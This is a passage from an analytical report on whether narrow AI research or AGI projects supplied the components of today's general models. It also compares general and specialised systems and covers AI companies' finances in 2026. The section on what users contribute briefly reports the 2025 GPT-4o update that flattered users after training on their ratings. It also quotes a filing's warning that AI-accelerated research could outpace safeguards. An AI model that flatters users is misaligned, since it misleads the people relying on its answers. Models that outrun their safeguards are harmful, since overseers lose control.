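Counting components gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much computation each advance saved. They compared 2023 methods with the LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before the transformer, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Switching to the transformer provided a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data provided a factor of 3.7. Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for about 72% of the total and the better balance for about 16%.

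A component designed for translation therefore accounted for most of the measured gain. The better balance between model size and training data came from DeepMind in 2022, which corrected advice OpenAI had published two years earlier. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million weights, far fewer than DeepSeek's model has. An earlier study also estimated a different total gain, 22,000-fold.

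They also found that the improvements overlapped. The separate gains from the changes they tested multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. This is the opposite of the synergy that Goertzel and Wigmore expected. However, the changes were mostly refinements, such as a better way of updating the weights, so the result is little evidence about combining perception with memory.

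### Reinforcement learning and tree search

After the initial training, DeepSeek has the model write a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It then changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. The strength of the change depends on

(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

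Much of the early work on reinforcement learning used board games. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM improved by playing against itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a very strong backgammon program. In 2006, Rémi Coulom developed a form of tree search for Go that estimates the value of a move by playing out many continuations partly at random. These programs were narrow, but Samuel used draughts to study how machines learn in general.

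DeepMind, whose declared goal was AGI, used reinforcement learning in its Atari program and combined it with tree search in AlphaGo. OpenAI, which had the same goal, published a training method in 2017 that it had tested on Atari games and simulated robots. DeepSeek's training method is a simplified version of it. Tree search has contributed less to language models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried tree search while developing an earlier reasoning model but could not get it to work well.

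Specialisation also returns during this stage. *DeepSeek-V4* says its developers trained separate models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. They then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had written. The specialists all started from the same general-purpose model, so they are not narrow AI in this report's sense. But engineers can evidently improve abilities separately and combine them afterwards, which fits Ng's view better than Voss's.

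### Learning from human preferences

Of the components in this history, learning from human preferences has one of the clearest links to concern about AGI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as scrambling an egg. They connected this to the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

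Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one closer to the desired behaviour. A second network learned to predict these choices, using the kind of formula given in the discussion of alignment, and its predictions served as the reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 used for each simulated robot task took less than an hour. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward.

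Other researchers had already trained systems to learn rewards from human judgements on simpler problems, and the formula goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. The AGI laboratories made the idea work at a much larger scale. OpenAI later used the method, which was developed with safety in mind, to make language models follow instructions. This helped to turn the models into products with paying customers within a few years.

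DeepSeek has since replaced this part, a separate network trained on human comparisons to give each answer a single score. For tasks without an easily checked answer, the model itself now evaluates answers against written criteria, and the developers need only a small set of human annotations.

### Who would have paid for scaling?

OpenAI published the first GPT in June 2018. It had 117 million weights and learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, and researchers then adjusted it for individual tasks. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had tried a similar two-stage method in 2015 with an older type of network, mainly to classify texts such as film reviews. OpenAI's distinctive contribution was to keep making the model larger. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT.

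Companies with ordinary products were also making larger models. Google released BERT, with up to 340 million weights, in October 2018 and was using it in its search engine a year later. Google's T5 had 11 billion weights in 2019, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020. Product demand could evidently support research on models of about this size, although Google and Microsoft also employed researchers interested in general language ability for its own sake.

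GPT-3 was ten times larger than Microsoft's model, but cost alone would not have stopped a company like Google from building it. Outside estimates put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5 million. Google's parent company took in that much revenue every 16 minutes in 2019. Salaries and failed experiments would have added to the cost, but not enough to make it unaffordable.

The harder problem was to justify the expense for any one product. An OpenAI study in January 2020 found that a model's average prediction error, measured by its loss, fell roughly in proportion to

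computation^−0.05.

Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by only about 11%. A translation company would have struggled to justify the extra computation, especially since a larger model also costs more each time a customer uses it. OpenAI was betting that small improvements in prediction would bring new abilities. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, but in 2020 no established product used that ability.

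OpenAI's charter named AGI as its goal, and the company was not yet selling access to its models when it trained GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The companies presented the deal as support for building AGI, although Microsoft also wanted customers for its cloud service. Product demand alone would probably have funded models of around 10 to 20 billion weights by 2020, and one like GPT-3 somewhat later. Other companies built models of GPT-3's size in 2021 and 2022, but they had its example to follow, so their speed doesn't show how long they would have taken without it.

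Credit for scaling is also hard to separate from credit for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. They measured a 7.9-fold advantage at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and they estimate about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computation. Translation researchers built the transformer, but much of its value appeared only in very large models.

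The table sets out the history so far. Where the inventors had several motives, it gives the main ones.

| Component | Origin | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Video games and film animation | Neither |
| Backpropagation | Engineering mathematics, then models of the mind; early use in reading postcodes and cheques | Mixed |
| Next-word prediction | Speech recognition and translation at IBM | Narrow task |
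| Residual connections | Image classification at Microsoft | Narrow task |
| Attention and the transformer | Machine translation, in Montreal and at Google | Narrow task |
| Mixture of experts | Speech sounds, then language modelling and translation | Narrow tasks |
| Reinforcement learning and tree search | Board games, then DeepMind's and OpenAI's agents | Narrow tasks, then AGI |
| Learning from human preferences | Simpler robotics research, then OpenAI and DeepMind | AGI and its safety |
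| Large-scale generative pre-training | Text classification at Google, then OpenAI | Narrow task, then AGI |

### Projects that called themselves AGI

None of the components in the table came directly from Goertzel's OpenCog, Wang's NARS, AIXI or Soar. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Soar is an architecture for general intelligence that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began in the early 1980s, before the label "AGI" existed.

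No citation study seems to have measured how much these projects influenced language models. None of the 40 references in Vaswani and colleagues' paper is a paper on any of the four projects, although one describes a translation network from DeepMind. This is only one paper, and reference lists omit influences that researchers forgot or absorbed indirectly, but the result is consistent with DeepSeek's design.

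Some of the projects found uses elsewhere. Soar's developers built simulated pilots for American military exercises in the 1990s, and in 2023 Princeton researchers drew on Soar's separate kinds of memory in a framework for language-model agents. Cisco has worked with NARS researchers on detecting unusual events in street-camera footage.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's agent, has had more influence, mostly through people. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) claims that the theory has contributed significantly to theoretical and practical questions in AI,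 but he is assessing his own work.

Shane Legg worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000 and later wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI under Hutter. According to Live Forever Club's *Shane Legg*, Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London's computational neuroscience unit. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg also co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences.

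Joel Veness and David Silver also worked with Hutter, on a program that approximated AIXI with tree search and learned a simplified version of *Pac-Man*. Veness then helped create the collection of Atari games that DeepMind used to test its agents, and Silver led the AlphaGo project. The Atari work, with its many different games, resembles a practical version of Hutter's question about how an agent should act in an unknown environment. The collaboration has lasted, and ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists a 2023 paper on neural networks by Legg, Hutter, Veness and others.

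Hutter also founded the compression prize discussed in the previous section. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* describes the prize's purpose as encouraging intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI". Well before OpenAI trained GPT, Hutter had seen that better prediction could lead towards general intelligence. There is little sign that the winning programs contributed to GPT's design, which came from work on speech and translation. AGI researchers therefore gave a reason to pursue prediction on a large scale, but most of the components came from people working on narrow tasks.

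### Limits of the history

Tracing the components of a successful model leaves out the approaches that failed. For example, companies developed thousands of expert systems in the 1980s, and current language models use almost nothing from them. This kind of history can therefore show that narrow work supplies a large share of what AGI needs (high coverage), but it gives very little information about what share of narrow work helps AGI (relevance).

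Counting components also leaves out how many researchers worked on each kind of research. If 10,000 researchers on narrow tasks produced eight of ten components and 100 researchers on AGI produced the other two, narrow research would have supplied 80% of the components, but the AGI researchers would have produced 25 times as many per person. Nobody has reliable figures for how many researchers there were in each group, and they would be hard to collect because many researchers have worked on both.

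The methods used in today's most general systems didn't necessarily succeed on merit. Hooker argues that an idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware. Her example is the capsule network, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. NARS and OpenCog don't consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, so cheap GPUs helped them far less than they helped neural networks. The absence of AGI-labelled methods from today's models is therefore weak evidence that those methods could never have worked.

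If language models don't lead to AGI, this history explains where chatbots came from but not where AGI will come from. Some components would probably still be useful, though. LeCun, who rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, has worked on world models that use transformers, and he trains them with backpropagation on GPUs. A brain emulation, by contrast, might need only the processors from the table.

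## Do general models now do the work of narrow systems?

Whether general models outperform specialised systems affects how much future spending on narrow products will also advance AGI. If a law firm's best contract checker is the latest general-purpose model, the engineers who improve it are also doing work that an AGI laboratory wants done. If a purpose-built checker stays ahead, law firms will pay for work on contracts that helps little with anything else.

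The specialised systems in these contests work in very different ways. Some teams design a network for one task from the start. Others train a general-purpose model further on one field, or leave the model unchanged and write software around it that searches for information or chooses between answers. When a system built around a general-purpose model wins, most of that system is still general-purpose.

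### Competitive programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. It compares o1, an early general reasoning model, with o3, its general successor, and with o1-ioi, a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Entrants had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each.

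OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model invent 256 test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. Score the groups, with penalties for programs that fail tests.
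4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The company also estimated how each system would rank on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without trained reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
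| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-built procedure | 2,724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating, and more than half of that gain came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests. o1's general successor scored 510 points higher than the specialised version. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a player with a 510-point lead should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

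At the olympiad itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, so it had often written a good program but failed to select it. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each, and it scored 396 when the testers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

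During training, o3 developed part of the engineers' procedure on its own. When it couldn't easily check an answer, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the outputs of the two. Checking one's work is useful in most programming, whereas the hand-built procedure helped only in contests of this kind.

The comparison shows that the specialised version's advantage lasted less than one generation of general models, so a company that had spent the year perfecting the selection procedure would have had little left to sell. It doesn't show that a general model would beat a specialised one given equal resources, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1 and on more recent data.

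Hand-built procedures remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used a similar method of grouping, ranking and submitting programs to bring an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further, combining selected problems, artificial training examples, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of answers. Its developers used the 2025 olympiad to choose their methods, so the 2026 problems are the fairer test. Specialisation seems to help teams with smaller models catch up with the leaders here.

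### The mathematical olympiad

In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and some solutions took days of computation.

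A year later, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, solved five of six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the olympiad's graders found its solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. The Decoder considered it most notable that Gemini no longer depended on the formal systems used the previous year.

The problems differed between the two years, so the seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that DeepMind trained Gemini on a collection of solutions and gave it hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Gemini was therefore a general model with some special preparation, much as Ng describes.

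The specialised systems of 2024 also relied partly on Gemini. DeepMind had used a version of it to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that the company was already trying a natural-language approach on the same problems, with promising results. The formal method still has the advantage that nobody has to trust a human grader to notice a mistake in a long proof.

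### Finance and medicine in the GPT-4 era

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) describes it as significantly better than earlier models at financial tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and GPT-4 did better on most of the public financial tests used to compare the two. Bloomberg still had private data that OpenAI lacked, and public tests can't measure how useful that data was to Bloomberg's customers.

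*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (February 2023) found that clinical models with only 345 million weights substantially outperformed much larger general models given just a few examples in their prompts. The tasks involved doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations and fragments that rarely appear in ordinary text.

In November 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* reported that GPT-4 had beaten Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, on all nine tests in a standard collection. The researchers used Medprompt, a prompting method whose steps require no medical expertise, and did not retrain GPT-4. Medprompt finds similar questions with worked answers, has the model reason step by step, and picks the most common answer from several attempts with the answer choices in different orders.

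With careful prompting, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, Med-PaLM 2, on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) gives GPT-4's score as 90.2%, which implies that Med-PaLM 2 got about 13.4% wrong. Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general Google model with medical tuning, so this doesn't compare a general model with a system built only for medicine. It shows that a stronger general model and careful prompting raised scores on these exams more than Google's medical tuning did.

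Exam questions have known answers, but doctors often ask questions for which they still have to find the evidence. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) found that general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2–10% of such questions. The figure was 24% for OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, and 58% for ChatRWD, which can run a new comparison of patient records on request. The grading wasn't blind, because reviewers could recognise each system by its format. Even so, a model can't cite a study it has no access to, and the specialised tools supplied evidence that the general models lacked.

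### The dispute over medical tools in 2026

General models can now search the web, which removes part of that advantage, but two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which kind of tool is better. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. In that study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all outperformed two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The tests included 500 benchmark questions graded by AI models and 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Three physicians from a panel of 12 reviewed each answer to the questions based on real queries.

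Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and each physician received questions in his or her specialty. The score is

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons,

so a system that wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30 scores +30%.

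| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% | +38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% |

Answer length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence still scored higher on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one.

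OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, though, and one of them analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. OpenEvidence has accused the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest and called for a retraction. Oermann stands by the results and told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

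The source of the questions may matter more than either company's motives. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, so each kind of tool won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of tool. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, a public test created at OpenAI, and OpenEvidence won there too, though by a smaller margin (14.1% on accuracy).

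Some doctors already divide their questions this way. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. In a market like this, customers would pay for both general reasoning and a specialised search service. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

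Smaller medical models also have mixed results. *PsychiatryBench* reports an average of 78.5% for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma was especially good at assigning specific diagnoses, but it trailed the best general models on open-ended tasks. It scored 81.7% on treatment plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, while the best general models reached about 96% on such tasks. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove medical training useless, because the general models were also newer and larger. But size can't be the only reason, because general models still tended to win when *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025)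 compared small models with one another.

### Where specialised systems remain the practical choice

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of successful specialisation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from known structures and comparisons of related proteins across species. Its designers also built geometry into the network. If amino acid A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 units apart. AlphaFold repeatedly adjusts its estimates for such triangles to make them more consistent.

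AlphaFold shares attention, residual connections, backpropagation and specialised AI chips with language models, but its treatment of triangles of amino acids and most of its data are specific to it. A chatbot can run AlphaFold for a user, just as GPT-4 could use Wolfram Alpha, but the chatbot then depends on the narrow system rather than replacing it.

Weather forecasting has less in common with work on general models. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It has about 37 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and passes information between neighbouring points on a model of the globe. It uses the same training method and chips as a language model, but its data and most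 of its design are different.

A driverless car has to react within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer. In 2024 Waymo published EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. It planned routes well, but it could process only a few video frames at a time, did not use the car's laser sensors and needed a lot of computation. Driving systems may therefore share much of their technology with general models but still need to be separate products.

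Recommendation systems choose from millions of videos or products, usually by making a quick shortlist and then ranking it more carefully. Their most valuable data are records of what people clicked, which belong to one company and change every hour. In 2024 Meta's engineers adapted ideas from the transformer to treat a person's sequence of actions much as a language model treats a sequence of words. The architecture is becoming more like that of language models, but learning to rank products better on a shopping page still does little to help a model write a contract.

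In other cases a small model does better because the task depends on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared systems for sorting patients' online messages, for example by recognising requests for repeat prescriptions. MacBERT, a model with 100 million weights trained on the hospital's own messages, outperformed a general model with 7 billion weights and a medical chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because neither of the larger models had seen the hospital's data. A general model given the hospital's sorting rules and some examples in its prompt might have done much better.

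### When does generality pay?

Even if a general model could match MacBERT, it might cost too much to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma model. MedGemma also beat much larger general models on some medical images.

Suppose that a specialised message sorter costs $200,000 to build and $0.0001 per message to run, while a general model needs no building but costs $0.0021 per message. The specialised system saves $0.002 each time, so it pays for itself after

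$200,000 / $0.002 = 100 million messages.

A hospital with 2,000 messages a day would take about 137 years to recover the cost, while a social network with a billion posts a day would take under three hours. The task also has to stay the same until the cost is recovered. If new rules made the company rebuild the sorter every year, it would need 100 million messages a year to break even. A specialised system therefore has the advantage over a general model only when the task is both large and stable.

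General training also helps when a task has little data. A few thousand translated sentences are too few to train a translation model from scratch, but a model already trained on a hundred other languages can apply much of what it learned to the new one. General models also suit customers who can't predict what they will need, because a user can describe a new task in a sentence. With narrow systems, someone has to find or build the right one and make it work with the others.

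By contrast, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that, with equal data and computing power, a thousand different narrow networks would beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective. It argues that a general system would take longer to train and check, and would respond more slowly. Nobody has tested this prediction. Narrow networks might well win with equal resources, but resources are seldom equal. The developer of a general model can spread its training cost over millions of customers, so it can afford far more data and computation than the developer of any one narrow product.

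A company can also use a general model to make a narrow one. The social network could have a large model label a million posts, check a sample by hand and train a small sorter to reproduce the labels. At $0.0021 per post, the labelling would cost $2,100, and after that the company would pay only to run the small model. Waymo similarly trains large driving models in its data centres and uses them to train smaller ones that run in the car.

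This complicates measuring overlap by looking at finished products. The sorter is narrow, but its builder chose to develop it with a general model, which counts as preferred use under the component test. A market full of small specialised systems could still provide steady income for the companies that make general ones. But that income would not pay for every improvement, because a model that already labels posts correctly doesn't need to get better at mathematics.

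### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, who want the field to specialise, proposed replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any task they can do and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill rather than by a list of skills it already has.

Part of their case rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next digit. If every continuation is equally likely, a program that expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, no more often than one that guesses. But the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. Patterns in the world tend to continue, and grammar learned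 from novels also helps with reading contracts. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but AGI as defined here doesn't have to be.

A more practical argument for specialisation is that resources are limited and training on one task can damage performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task. They cite models such as DeepSeek's, which send each input to a few of many internal networks, as evidence that specialisation works. Specialisation may work inside such a model, but the developer still trains, improves and sells it as one general product.

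The programming contest is some evidence against their view. They accept Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. But they reply that although a protein system may need less knowledge of proteins as computers improve, it will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. By the same reasoning, o1-ioi should have benefited from concentrating on the olympiad. It did, but o3, a more powerful model without that focus, later overtook it. Because o3 also used more computing power, the result doesn't cleanly refute their argument.

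MedGemma is a fairer test because it can be compared with Gemma 3, the general Google models of the same size on which it is based. The medical training made MedGemma better at medicine, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict, but *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports only minor losses on general tests. At least in this case, a developer could specialise a model without losing much generality.

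The paper also repeats LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate when a language model writes one word after another, as they do when a robot predicts many steps ahead. The argument holds only if the model never goes back to correct anything. By comparing its fast program with a slow, simple one, o3 could find some of its own mistakes, and its olympiad score suggests that such checking helps with long problems. It helps less in fields where a model has no reliable way to check its work.

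Contest results can't settle whether human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that even Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, plays badly compared with a computer. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without those limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people achieve in practice.

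Their alternative is closer to AGI than its name suggests. A system that could learn to surpass people at every task would easily meet this report's definition of AGI. It might do so by producing a separate specialist for each job, such as one for proteins and another for laundry. Each specialist could be as narrow as AlphaFold, but the system that produced them would be general, and its developers would have to solve much the same problems of learning and transfer as any other AGI project.

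## Does building products speed up or slow down AGI research?

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system can excel at everything, partly because resources are limited. A company that sells AI while trying to build AGI faces a similar limit, because both activities draw on the same money, chips, staff and management time. Paying customers add to these resources, but serving them also uses some.

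### Who pays for the research?

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses it to break down the company's finances for the first half of the year. Customers paid $16.3 billion. Running the Claude models for them cost $2.4 billion, and partner fees and marketing cost about $3.2 billion, which left $10.7 billion. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of computing power. Customer payments therefore covered all of that computing power and most of the company's other costs, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million.

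Third-quarter figures are also available, but their quality varies. Anthropic's come from an amended S-1, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies don't normally have such interim figures audited, but they are legally liable for what they file. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. The figure for its operating loss comes from another unnamed source, as repeated in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

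| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 97% | About 48% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Source | Company filings, interim figures | Unnamed sources and press reports |

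Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and OpenAI's from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, also citing unnamed sources. That looks too high, since EconoTimes reports that the rate was already about $50 billion at the end of September and hadn't changed by the end of November. The two companies count revenue differently, so the table is only a rough comparison.

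Products also help companies raise money from investors. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies added $26 billion. The total is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year, although some of the money went to existing shareholders who were also selling. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, had raised about $3 billion by late 2025. Investors will evidently fund AGI research alone, but so far they have put far more money into companies with customers.

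Anthropic's reliance on revenue also means that its research now depends on sales growing roughly as planned. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company could go bankrupt if it plans for sales to grow tenfold in a year and they grow only fivefold.

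### Do customers take chips away from researchers?

Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The same chip can serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night. But the company says customers want more computing power than it can supply, so any chip used for research could have brought in revenue instead.

Despite that shortage, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold. Both could grow partly because of timing. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a sudden rush of customers can take chips from researchers this month and pay for more chips next year.

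Other companies show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so they include projections for the final quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI has made similar estimates for Anthropic and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed their shares.

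| Company | Period | Research and training | Serving users | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | At least 66% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
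| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI calls its 2025 estimate for Anthropic somewhat speculative, because it rests on press reports of the company's forecasts.

None of these figures separates AGI research from work on next year's product. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and training in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work. Those experiments could include both testing a new kind of memory and making a chatbot's tone friendlier. If the same general-purpose model is both the product and the route to AGI, the distinction may not matter much. But someone who thinks AGI needs a different method could conclude that nearly all of the $5 billion went to work that does little to advance it.

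### What users contribute besides money

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Its tests before release had looked good, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

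The episode supports both sides. Millions of users exposed an alignment failure that a small group of testers had not stopped, and alignment matters for AGI. But the users' ratings had helped cause the failure. People reward answers they enjoy, so a company that trains on their approval may make its model more pleasant without making it more capable.

Researchers also use the products in their own work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This figure measures usage, not how much the agents speed up research. Anthropic appears to expect a large effect, though. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), the company warned that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models improve faster than its safeguards.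 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan to make AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, coding agents bring in money for the research and also do some of it.

### Why products might slow research down

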